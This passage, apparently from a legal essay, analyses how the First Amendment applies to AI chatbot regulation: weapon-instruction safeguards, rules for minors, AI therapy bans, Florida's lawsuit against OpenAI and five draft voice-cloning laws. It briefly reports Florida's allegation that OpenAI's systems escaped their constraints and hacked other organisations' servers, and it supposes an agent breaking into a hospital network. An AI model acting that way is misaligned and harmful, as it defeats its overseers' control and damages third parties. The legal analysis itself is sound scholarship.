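- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is expression, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding.
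- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected, but called for intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a computer do things.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit upheld an order against it under intermediate scrutiny, because Congress had targeted the program's function and not the information in it.

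These cases give a state good support for restricting software that causes harm by running. If a model working as an agent could break into a hospital's network by itself, a rule requiring the developer to remove or contain that ability would resemble the rule in *Corley*, since the damage would not depend on anybody reading what the model wrote.

#### The reply

Instructions for a weapon differ because they do nothing until a person understands them and decides to act. A state that makes a model withhold them is worried about what readers will learn, so on this view the rule is content-based. This reply is consistent with Barthold's argument from readers' rights. FIRE, a free-speech group, also treats AI output as protected expression.

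*Corley* supports the critics. The Second Circuit explained that a blueprint or a recipe produces no result without human comprehension and action, whereas code can make a computer act at once. A chatbot's written answer about a weapon is like the recipe. The state's best response is an earlier decision by the same court, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned a program that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures. The court denied the signals full protection because the seller had told customers to follow them without using their own judgment. A chatbot that guides someone through a task step by step, correcting mistakes from photographs, comes closer to *Vartuli* than a textbook does. But a person assembling a weapon is still making choices, and the Second Circuit later read *Vartuli* narrowly in *Corley*.

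#### The argument from crime

The Lawfare article also argues that even if the output is expression, dangerous instructions would almost certainly be speech integral to crime or speech that assists foreign terrorists.

The closest precedent on crime is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer had followed a manual for hired murderers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim that the publisher had aided the murders. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests has no such intent. *Rice* supports punishing someone who sets up a chatbot to help killers, but it does not show that a developer may be penalised for failing to prevent every harmful answer.

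Congress wrote a similar limit into a 1999 law on teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The law applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the student intends to use it that way. Challengers would cite that law as a less restrictive alternative. It rarely applies to a chatbot, because the company usually doesn't know a user's plans until later.

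In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach a Kurdish group how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The government had designated the group as terrorist, and a federal statute forbade training such groups. The government asked the Supreme Court to apply the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. The Court refused because whether the activists broke the law depended on what they said. It applied a more demanding test and still upheld the statute, 6 to 3, deferring to Congress and the executive on national security.

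*Holder* thus weakens the claim that a safeguard rule is content-neutral, but it also shows that a content-based rule about dangerous knowledge can survive. The Court stressed that the statute covered only speech coordinated with listed groups, not independent advocacy. Most chatbot users have no link to any such group, so a state could not rely on *Holder* alone to defend a safeguard rule.

#### Instructions that are already public

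SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The closest thing to a clear test between the two sides would be a state law without that exclusion that required every chatbot to refuse any request for instructions on making a weapon, even instructions held in a public library.

The function argument is weak here. If the same text is on a library shelf, the model gives its reader little new ability, and restricting the model would not remove the danger. A defender could say that a chatbot finds the text faster, but the state would need evidence that speed matters, because courts applying intermediate scrutiny expect a law to reduce a real harm directly. The crime argument also fails, because most people who ask are students, novelists or worried citizens with no criminal purpose.

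The law would probably fail strict scrutiny. It would not cover books or search engines, which suggests that it would not achieve its aim, and it would stop a chatbot from explaining a historical attack in any useful detail. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper was not liable for printing a name, partly because the police had already released it.

A state could strengthen its case by showing that the danger comes from assembling scattered facts. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had worked from public sources. The judge thought the article could still speed up another country's weapons programme. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. A model that collects scattered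 facts, fills the gaps and corrects the user's errors adds much more than that article did. A rule limited to that added help would have a strong factual basis and would serve a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, which a later lawsuit could not do.

The version safest from a First Amendment challenge would, like SB 1047, require developers to test whether a model seriously increases a user's ability to cause mass casualties, let them choose how to reduce that risk, and exclude information that is already public. Such a rule has a fair chance under either legal test, and a much better one than a list of forbidden subjects.

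### Chatbots that minors use

States defend many chatbot rules as protection for children, and the test a court applies depends on which of two Supreme Court decisions fits the rule.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. States have long been able to bar sales to children of sexual material that adults may buy, but the Court refused to extend that exception to violence. It dismissed studies that showed only a correlation between violent games and small effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. It also noted that parents could already use a voluntary rating system.

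In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to Texas's age-check law because the case involved the older exception for sexual material. Barthold reads the decision as confined to that category, which does not include a homework answer or a conversation about loneliness. He therefore expects *Brown* to govern bans on companion chatbots for minors, including a Minnesota bill and the federal GUARD Act. He adds that teenagers use such chatbots for religious discussion and ordinary chat as well as for the exchanges that worry legislators.

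#### The Ohio ruling

States can now cite an appeals court decision against that reading. An Ohio law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account on a site that children can reasonably be expected to visit. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a divided Sixth Circuit panel reversed a ruling that had blocked the law.

Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, found the law content-based because officials could consider a site's subject matter and its choice of celebrities when deciding whether children were likely to visit, and because the law exempted comment sections on established news outlets. He applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law passed. He wrote that Ohio's law, unlike the video-game law, does not control which ideas children may encounter, and that the state's evidence was stronger. That evidence included a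 Surgeon General's advisory that linked heavy use to depression and anxiety.

Clay also addressed the objection in *Brown* that a consent rule imposes the government's judgment "subject to a parental veto". He argued that a parent's involvement reduces the harm of unsupervised use whether or not the parent approves of the content. He warned that his reasoning would not let a state censor information about American history or medical services.

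No other judge joined that analysis. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed only that the suit should fail, because NetChoice had not identified everything the law covers, as *Moody* requires. She considered the evidence at length and acknowledged that most of it showed correlation. One study she cited, which used Facebook's staggered rollout across American colleges, associated its arrival with a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety over the baseline. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. The panel therefore held only that this challenge failed, not that parental-consent laws satisfy strict scrutiny.

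The ruling is also an outlier. CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* reports that NetChoice has won against similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice.

Clay would not have let NetChoice argue on behalf of children, because its members profit from use that may be hurting those children. This could matter more for chatbots than his view of *Brown*. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive its chatbots' words. If other judges followed Clay, a chatbot company accused of harming children could not make that argument and would have to show that the output was its own speech, which is harder. But Clay called the conflict of interest unusual, and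 Batchelder read the precedents on this point differently.

A state could copy Ohio's approach by requiring parental consent for accounts on companion apps. It would need evidence about chatbots, since the studies in the Ohio case concerned feeds, likes and contact with strangers.

#### SB 243, duty by duty

California's companion-chatbot law contains several duties besides the notice that the chatbot is artificial, and a court could reach different results on each.

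The provision on sexual material is the easiest to defend. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The speech it restricts is close to the category in *Paxton*. The provision is also narrow, since a chatbot can still answer a teenager's question about contraception.

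The law also requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. This duty covers adults as well as minors, so the state cannot defend it by pointing to children's limited rights. The referral is compelled speech with a point of view, roughly that the user is in danger and should get help. Barthold still thinks the referral requirement could survive strict scrutiny, because preventing suicide is a compelling interest and the message reaches the person at the moment of need.

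The protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Barthold objects to this requirement because the operator's safest course is to end the conversation. That cuts off someone who chose to ask for help, which may do more harm than continuing. Requiring only a referral would be less restrictive. California could answer that the law does not cover careful replies, and a court could adopt that reading to save the provision. Operators might still be too cautious, since injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

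Barthold also worries that rules for minors lead companies to check everyone's age. SB 243 reduces that risk because its duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. A law that covered any minor who might be using the service would burden adults much more.

### Professional advice

New York's S7263 would stop a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine, law and psychology. A tenant who asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit might get no answer. Barthold points out that the rule would most hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer, and that it could cover a plain explanation of a statute.

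States used to defend limits on advice as regulations of professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally. Colorado made that argument for its ban on conversion therapy. *The First Amendment in Therapy*, in the Syracuse Law Review, recounts that the trial and appeals courts accepted it. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Chiles*. According to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law regulated speech directly when applied to talk therapy.

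CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, feared the decision could put speech-only treatment beyond the reach of licensing and malpractice law. If she is right, limits on AI advice are at serious risk of being struck down. But Colorado's law took a side, letting counsellors help a young client accept a gender identity but not change it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting the content of treatment without taking a side would be a harder case.

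#### Bans on AI therapy

Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative work but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. The law does not cover self-help materials, peer support or religious counselling.

After *Chiles*, Illinois can no longer expect to win by calling therapy conduct. It has three better arguments, and none is certain:

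1. The law favours no viewpoint. It forbids AI therapy that affirms a client's beliefs as well as therapy that challenges them.
2. The law concerns who may practise. In September 2025, before *Chiles*, the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to New York's rule against practising law without a licence, in a case about volunteers who wanted to advise people sued for debt. *Chiles* puts that ruling in some doubt, and it does not bind courts in Illinois.
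3. No licensed human is speaking. Chiles had her own right to speak, while a chatbot company must first persuade the court that the output is protected.

A challenger would say that the Illinois law restricts speech based on its subject, because a chatbot may discuss a user's diet at length but not treat her depression. The exemption for religious counselling would help the challenger, since it means the law allows one kind of talk about emotional distress and forbids another. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why a clear notice, a crisis protocol and liability for bad care would not be enough.

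Other states have chosen narrower rules. Nevada forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care, which is largely a rule against misleading commercial speech. Utah's HB 452 lets chatbots hold therapy-like conversations but requires them to disclose that they are not human, protect users' data and avoid hidden advertising. Barthold still worries that the Utah law's requirement for detailed safety policies will make companies avoid the subject of mental health, since nobody can say exactly where life advice ends and therapy begins. He thinks states should prohibit false claims of a licence and deception that leads people to skip professional help. Those limits are much easier to defend, although they would not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice that isn't deceptive.

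### Liability after harm

A state can also sue after someone gets hurt. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

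A lawsuit does not avoid the First Amendment. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, courts have treated a damages award for speech as a government restriction on it. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) combines accusations that call for different tests:

- Deception. The state says that OpenAI told families ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing of its dangers. If Florida proves that these were misleading statements to customers, the First Amendment does not protect them.
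- Design. The state objects to features that promote compulsive use, to weak age checks, and to a memory function that was on by default and let the chatbot simulate a personal bond. These claims resemble the product claims that Conway allowed in *Garcia*. OpenAI can argue that some of them are really about what the chatbot said.
- Content. The state says that ChatGPT makes "harmful information" readily available, including tips on eating disorders, self-harm and mass murder. Liability for that would punish the communication of information, so the state would probably face strict scrutiny or have to fit the output into an unprotected category.

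Florida alleges that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as human by using the word "I" and emotional language, an accusation on the border between deception and content. A chatbot that denied being a machine would be making a false statement. But penalizing the pronoun alone would regulate style, and a short notice that the chatbot is a machine would correct any mistake with less interference in speech.

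Courts have been reluctant to impose liability for dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a "product" under product liability law and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. OpenAI is making a similar argument in three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's position that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

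The comparison with *Winter* is imperfect because the publisher there did not write the book, and the book could not respond to a reader who seemed confused or violent. If evidence showed that a chatbot kept advising a user who had announced an attack, the case would look more like *Rice*, though the state would still have to prove what someone at the company knew. The First Amendment leaves more room for liability based on a company's knowledge than for liability based only on the availability of a fact.

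#### The request to restrict ChatGPT now

In September 2026 a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman to the state court where Florida had filed it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had brought only state-law claims, and a federal defence such as the First Amendment does not by itself move a case to federal court. State judges will therefore decide the free-speech questions first.

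On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction. It wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and from letting minors use ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request is based partly on a series of incidents in which, the state says, OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into other organisations' servers (Sutton 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

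The request for guardrails fits the reasoning in *Corley*, because evidence that a model hacked servers concerns what the system did. An order to stop developing models is a drastic remedy, though. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT is weaker, because it would restrict far more speech than the law in *Brown*, under which a parent could still buy a violent game for a child. A ban on minors would also come before any finding that OpenAI broke the law, and courts presume that such prior restraints are invalid. An order aimed at particular features, or one that let parents decide, would be easier to defend.

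### Laws said to alter truthful answers

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, particularly any that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or compel disclosures that violate the First Amendment. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to produce false results.

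An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so the order matters mainly for the arguments it directs agencies to make. One such argument is that a state law requiring inaccurate output conflicts with the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. It is hard to see a conflict where a company could obey the state law and tell its customers how it had adjusted the output.

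The First Amendment argument is better, but its strength depends on what the AI system does. Suppose a state made chatbots leave out accurate crime statistics because the statistics might encourage prejudice. The rule would suppress true statements because of their message and would almost certainly fail. Colorado's law mainly addressed systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in those decisions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" and still be a rule about conduct. On that reasoning, a state may forbid a lender to act on a discriminatory score even if the score predicts defaults accurately.

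xAI sued to block the Colorado law in April 2026, arguing that it would have to build the state's views on discrimination into its chatbot Grok. The company's position was stronger for a general chatbot than it would have been for a loan-scoring program, because users ask Grok for opinions and explanations. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but relied on equal protection: the law did not count efforts to increase diversity as discrimination, and the department said this favoured some groups over others. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that emphasises notice to the people affected. No court appears to have decided whether the original law made models alter truthful answers.

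If courts accept the truthful-output argument, it will also bind the federal government. Barthold asks progressives to imagine a president deciding what chatbots may say about immigration enforcement or slavery. A July 2025 order already requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and a federal law imposing that standard on every chatbot would face strict scrutiny.

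## One harm written into law five ways

Lawmakers can write a ban on deception with cloned voices in several ways, and the wording affects both the law's chances in court and the harms it covers. Such deception is well documented. When the FCC ruled on AI voices in 2024, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described parents who had heard what sounded like their child on the phone, claiming to have been kidnapped. FIRE's *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to scammers after they imitated his company's chief financial officer on a video call.

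Here are five short drafts against that harm:

1. The ban: "No one may use software to copy a real person's voice, or share the result."
2. The consent rule: "No one may make a telephone call in an artificial voice without the prior consent of the person called."
3. The label rule: "Anyone who knowingly publishes or sends synthetic audio must say aloud at the start that it is synthetic."
4. The election rule: "In the 90 days before an election, no one may distribute a cloned voice that they know, or should know, will deceive voters about a candidate or about how to vote."
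5. The damages rule: "Anyone who impersonates another person by any means, intending to deceive, must compensate those who lose money, work or a vote as a result."

### How each draft would fare in court

#### The ban

The ban applies based on how the sound is made. The same words are legal in the speaker's own voice, so the ban is content-neutral on its face, and a court would probably start with intermediate scrutiny.

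The state must then choose which interest to assert. Preventing deception is important, but it concerns what listeners believe, and after *McCullen* that could make the ban content-based. Protecting people's control over their own voices, as likeness laws do, is a safer interest, but it does not explain why the ban stops people from cloning their own voices or letting someone else do it. The ban would therefore probably fail on tailoring, even under the more lenient test.

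#### The consent rule

The draft covers phone calls in an artificial voice, whatever the caller says, so intermediate scrutiny applies. The government's interest is privacy. Congress found in 1991 that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", and the FCC quoted that finding when it applied the existing federal consent rule to AI voices. The draft is well tailored because callers can ask permission first or use a live person. It would probably survive, as similar laws have since 1995.

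Scammers will not ask for consent, but the rule makes them easier to sue because a plaintiff has to prove only that the voice was artificial and that nobody agreed to the call. The FCC also thought that people who had never agreed to such calls would have reason to be suspicious of them.

#### The label rule

This rule also applies based on the method used, but it compels speech. A state would argue for intermediate scrutiny because the duty applies to audio on any subject. Outside advertising, though, a court may well apply strict scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit normally does to compelled noncommercial speech.

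The government's interest is again preventing deception. On tailoring, supporters and critics disagree about how much a label burdens speech. The Regulatory Review's *Does the First Amendment Protect AI Generated Speech?* presents labels as a middle ground between a ban and no rule. It cites the AI Labeling Act, a Senate bill that would require a disclosure on AI-generated images, video and other media. *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, a 2025 law review note, argues that a label on a deepfake compels the speaker to disclose only a fact.

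FIRE replies that a label on every use of AI tells people little about whether a message is deceptive. An advertisement might use AI only to generate a shot of a cornfield, and the label could make viewers distrust an honest message. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a broader objection from the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert, who think the law should never require labels on political content, partly because governments could abuse the power.

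The label rule would probably survive for advertising and fail for songs, films and private conversations. Mixed evidence on whether labels change beliefs would make the rule harder to defend under any strict test.

#### The election rule

An official has to decide what a recording conveys about a candidate or a vote and whether it is true. The trigger is therefore content-based, so strict scrutiny applies. Honest elections are a compelling interest, but California, Hawaii and Montana, defending similar laws, all failed to show that narrower measures would not work.

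The 2025 note argues that such bans are content-neutral limits on the manner of speech. That position is hard to reconcile with the rulings in those three states. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues instead that AI-generated political misinformation remains protected because it fits none of the established exceptions.

An exception for labeled fakes, like the one in Montana's law, would probably not save the draft. A court might uphold the words about how to vote, given the Supreme Court's remark in *Mansky*, the case about political clothing at polling places.

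#### The damages rule

The draft applies to deliberate deception that causes someone a loss. This closely follows fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect, so most applications need only a rational basis. When the loss comes from damage to a person's reputation, as when an employer fires someone over a fake recording, the draft works more like defamation law. Its requirement of intent to deceive should then satisfy the actual-malice standard in *Sullivan*.

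The interest in compensating victims is plain, and the proof of intent and loss does the work of tailoring. The draft would probably survive.

It would be less secure if the state extended it to the companies that make voice-cloning software, regardless of what they knew. Minnesota did something similar with nudification tools. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) suggests that the Eighth Circuit's review of that law may settle what state of mind the government must prove against an AI company.

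### Ten cases

The ten cases below are fictional. In the first five, someone uses a cloned voice to deceive people:

1. Scam call. A caller phones a woman at home in her grandson's cloned voice and persuades her to send $8,000 for bail.
2. False polling date. A recorded call to 5,000 mobile phones, in the county clerk's cloned voice, says that voting has moved to Wednesday. The clerk corrects it within hours, and nobody can prove that they missed the vote because of it.
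3. Fake confession. Two days before an election, someone posts a recording in which a candidate's cloned voice admits to taking a bribe. She loses narrowly and cannot prove that the recording was the reason.
4. False order. On a video call, an accountant hears his manager's cloned voice and transfers $200,000 to a thief.
5. Faked insult. A colleague posts a recording in which a head teacher's cloned voice mocks her pupils, and the school dismisses her.

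In the other five, the speech is lawful under current First Amendment law or would be if the draft did not exist:

6. Satire. A month before the election, a comedian posts a song in which the governor's cloned voice boasts about potholes. The governor is running again, and a few listeners think the song is real.
7. Dubbed film. With an actor's agreement, a studio clones her voice for the Spanish version of her film.
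8. Patient. A man who has lost his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, phones his bank using a clone of his old voice.
9. Campaign message. A candidate clones her own voice to phone voters in four languages with the correct polling date. She has not asked their permission.
10. Honest mistake. A radio station in a hurry broadcasts the fake confession as news without checking it properly. It is careless but not reckless, and *Sullivan* protects careless errors about candidates.

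A draft law covers a harm if the person doing the deceiving would violate it. It burdens lawful speech if it makes a lawful speaker stop, add something to the speech, ask permission or run a real risk of a lawsuit.

| Case | Ban | Consent rule | Label rule | Election rule | Damages rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam call | Reached | Reached | Reached | Missed | Reached |
| False polling date | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached | Missed |
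| Fake confession | Reached | Missed | Reached | Reached | Missed |
| False order | Reached | Missed | Reached | Missed | Reached |
| Faked insult | Reached | Missed | Reached | Missed | Reached |
| **Harms reached** | **5 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **5 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **3 of 5** |
| Satire | Burdened | Free | Burdened | Burdened | Free |
| Dubbed film | Burdened | Free | Burdened | Free | Free |
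| Patient | Burdened | Burdened | Burdened | Free | Free |
| Campaign message | Burdened | Burdened | Burdened | Free | Free |
| Honest mistake | Burdened | Free | Free | Burdened | Free |
| **Lawful speech burdened** | **5 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **0 of 5** |
| Likely result in court | Fails | Survives | Fails outside advertising | Mostly fails | Survives |

The counts depend on the choice of cases. If the false polling date had appeared on social media instead of in a phone call, the consent rule would not have covered it. The counts also weigh all burdens equally, although having to say a sentence before a song burdens the comedian less than a ban on the song. A draft can also cover a harm without preventing it, because people who ignore fraud law will ignore a label rule too.

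The zero for the damages rule is slightly too low, because the governor could still sue the comedian, who would have to pay a lawyer to show that she never meant to deceive anyone.

### How a content-neutral rule can fail

The ban and the label rule are likely to lose in court even though their triggers are neutral. Courts have struck down neutral rules for several reasons, and each is relevant to at least one of the drafts.

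#### Closing a whole medium

In December 1990 Margaret Gilleo put a sign on her lawn in Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis, that read "Say No to War in the Persian Gulf, Call Congress Now". The police told her that a city ordinance prohibited such signs. After a court blocked the ordinance, the city passed another. It allowed house-number signs, "for sale" signs and a few other kinds, but prohibited the letter-sized peace sign she had since put in her window.

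In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the city's sign ordinance and its exemptions were content-neutral, but struck it down because it nearly eliminated a "venerable means of communication that is both unique and important". The city said that residents could still use letters, phone calls, bumper stickers and handheld signs. The Court answered that a sign at home is cheap, reaches the neighbours and shows who holds the opinion, so a peace sign on a retired general's lawn means something different from the same words on a passing car.

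A state defending the ban on voice cloning could say that cloning is too new to be venerable. It could also cite a 1984 case in which the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on posting signs on public property, such as utility poles, partly because posting them there was not a uniquely valuable way to communicate. This second argument works fairly well against the comedian, who could hire an impressionist, and the studio, which could hire dubbing actors.

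It does not work against the patient, because his family and friends recognize him by his voice, much as Gilleo's neighbours knew from her lawn whose sign it was. They could not recognize him by a generic synthetic voice. *Ladue* is therefore a strong precedent for him and a weaker one for the comedian and the studio.

#### Burdening too much harmless speech

A content-neutral rule can restrict too much speech even if it leaves a medium open. The Massachusetts law in *McCullen* kept nearly everyone 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, whatever they wanted to say. The Supreme Court agreed that the law was content-neutral but struck it down without dissent, because it excluded even people who wanted a quiet conversation on the pavement and the state had not shown that prosecuting those who blocked the doors would not work.

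The same reasoning applies to the ban on voice cloning. If a state can prosecute the person who impersonated the grandson, it has to explain why it must also stop the studio and the patient from cloning voices.

The label rule has a similar problem, though a state could reduce the burden by letting a short tone serve as the whole notice. When the FCC proposed in 2024 that callers disclose AI voices, it asked whether the disclosure should include a special tone. A tone would interrupt a song or conversation less than a sentence would, but listeners would have to learn what it meant.

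#### Singling out a few speakers

A legislature might try to spare ordinary users by applying the label rule only to podcasts with more than a million listeners. The danger is that such a threshold can single out a few speakers, as Minnesota's tax on paper and ink did. The state exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink a publication used each year, so only 11 publishers owed the tax in 1974. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total tax.

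In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court faulted a Minnesota tax for treating the press differently from other businesses and for falling on only a few publishers. The Court had no evidence that legislators wanted to punish anyone and did not need any to reach its decision. Minnesota argued that the tax was lighter than the ordinary sales tax would have been, but the Court rejected this defence because a state that can single out the press for a light burden can later threaten it with a heavy one.

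The decision does not prohibit every size threshold. The Court said that newspapers must obey general economic laws, such as antitrust and labour law, and *Turner* allows the law to treat different media somewhat differently. A threshold based on a software company's revenue is easier to defend than one based on a podcast's audience, because the software company is not the press and large companies can better afford to comply. Neither threshold would do much to stop the scam call, since a scammer needs no audience and can use software from a small supplier.

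#### Leaving the same harm free in another form

A talented mimic could phone the grandmother and take the same $8,000 without violating any of the first four drafts. So could someone who sent her a text message claiming to be her grandson. All four drafts are therefore what lawyers call underinclusive, because they don't cover other speech that does the same harm. The ban is also overinclusive, because it restricts too much harmless speech.

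Underinclusiveness alone does not usually defeat a neutral law, because a legislature may address a problem in parts. But it weakens the state's evidence. The Court noted in *Ladue* that exemptions can make the government's stated reason less believable. The city said it wanted less visual clutter, yet it exempted some signs because it considered them too important to prohibit. A state that bans cloned voices but not mimicry has to show that cloning adds something, such as speed or low cost.

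Narrowing a law to help it survive a First Amendment challenge can also create gaps. The 2025 note gives two examples from the 2024 presidential campaign. In June 2023, Ron DeSantis shared an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, too early for Michigan's law, which covers only the 90 days before an election. In August 2024, Trump shared a fake endorsement from Taylor Swift, which many state laws would not cover because they apply only to fakes that hurt a candidate.

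The damages rule avoids this problem by covering impersonation "by any means". *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar argument that platforms should apply the same policy to harmful content whether or not AI made it. But it also notes that platforms had no policies for highly realistic fiction before generative AI because it was rare, so a rule that ignores technology can miss a problem that the technology made common.

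### Exemptions for sympathetic uses

The obvious way to fix an overinclusive law is to exempt the people it should not burden. Each exemption then raises the question of whether an official can apply it without reading or listening to the speech.

The patient is the most sympathetic speaker. In 2024 the FCC proposed exempting artificial-voice calls by people like him, who have speech or hearing disabilities, from the federal consent rule, as long as the calls contain no advertising. The Commission expected few such calls, mostly to people who knew the caller.

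The part about disability depends on who is calling and why they need the technology, while the advertising condition depends on what the caller says. If the patient ran a business from home and phoned a possible customer to advertise it, he would lose the exemption. A court might accept the condition, since advertising has less protection than other speech. If the court rejected the condition, it could strike down the whole exemption, as the Supreme Court did in *Barr*, and the patient would again need consent for every call.

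A legislature could do without the exemption by defining "artificial voice" more narrowly. The FCC reasoned that cloned-voice messages use an artificial voice "because a person is not speaking them". A statute could exclude calls in which a person chooses the words during the conversation, which would exempt the patient without mentioning disability or advertising. It would also exempt a scammer who typed the grandson's lines in real time, though the damages rule would still cover him.

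Exemptions from the ban and the label rule are harder to write. The law must exempt satire to protect the comedian and news to protect the radio station, so someone has to decide whether each recording counts as satire or news.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a tax with that feature in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987). Arkansas taxed sales of general magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals. *Arkansas Times*, which published articles on religion and sports among other subjects, had to pay. The Court held that the tax was content-based because officials had to examine what a magazine printed to know whether it owed tax.

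A broad rule without exemptions burdens too much speech, but adding exemptions may make it content-based. Repealing them would not necessarily help because, as the Court observed in *Ladue*, a law that prohibits too much speech would still do so without its exemptions.

The ban could exempt anyone who has permission from the person whose voice they clone. That would allow the studio, which has the actor's agreement, and the patient and the candidate calling voters, who use their own voices. A judge could check permission without considering the message. The ban would still reach all five harms but would burden two lawful uses instead of five. Those two, the satire and the honest mistake, both concern a politician who would never have given permission, so sparing them would require an exemption that depends on content.

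### Surviving in court against reaching the harm

The ban and the label rule reach every harm, but they also burden the most lawful speech, and both would likely fail in court, entirely or in large part. The consent rule, which reaches two harms, and the damages rule, which reaches three, would probably survive. A state could pass both, which would reach four of the five harms and burden only the patient's call and the candidate's message. A better definition of "artificial voice" could exempt the patient's call.

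The rules work together because they require different proof. The damages rule requires a victim with a measurable loss, so it doesn't cover a call that gives a false polling date, where the harm is spread over thousands of voters. The consent rule covers that call even if every voter ignored it, because it doesn't require a loss.

Neither covers the fake confession, and every draft that does also burdens the satire. The two recordings use the same technology to imitate the same kind of person at the same time of year. They differ only in what the politician's voice says, whether the speaker intends people to believe it, and how many people do.

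The candidate could still sue for defamation without proving that she would otherwise have won the election. She would have to show a knowing or reckless falsehood, which would protect the comedian and the radio station. But a judgment would come long after the election.
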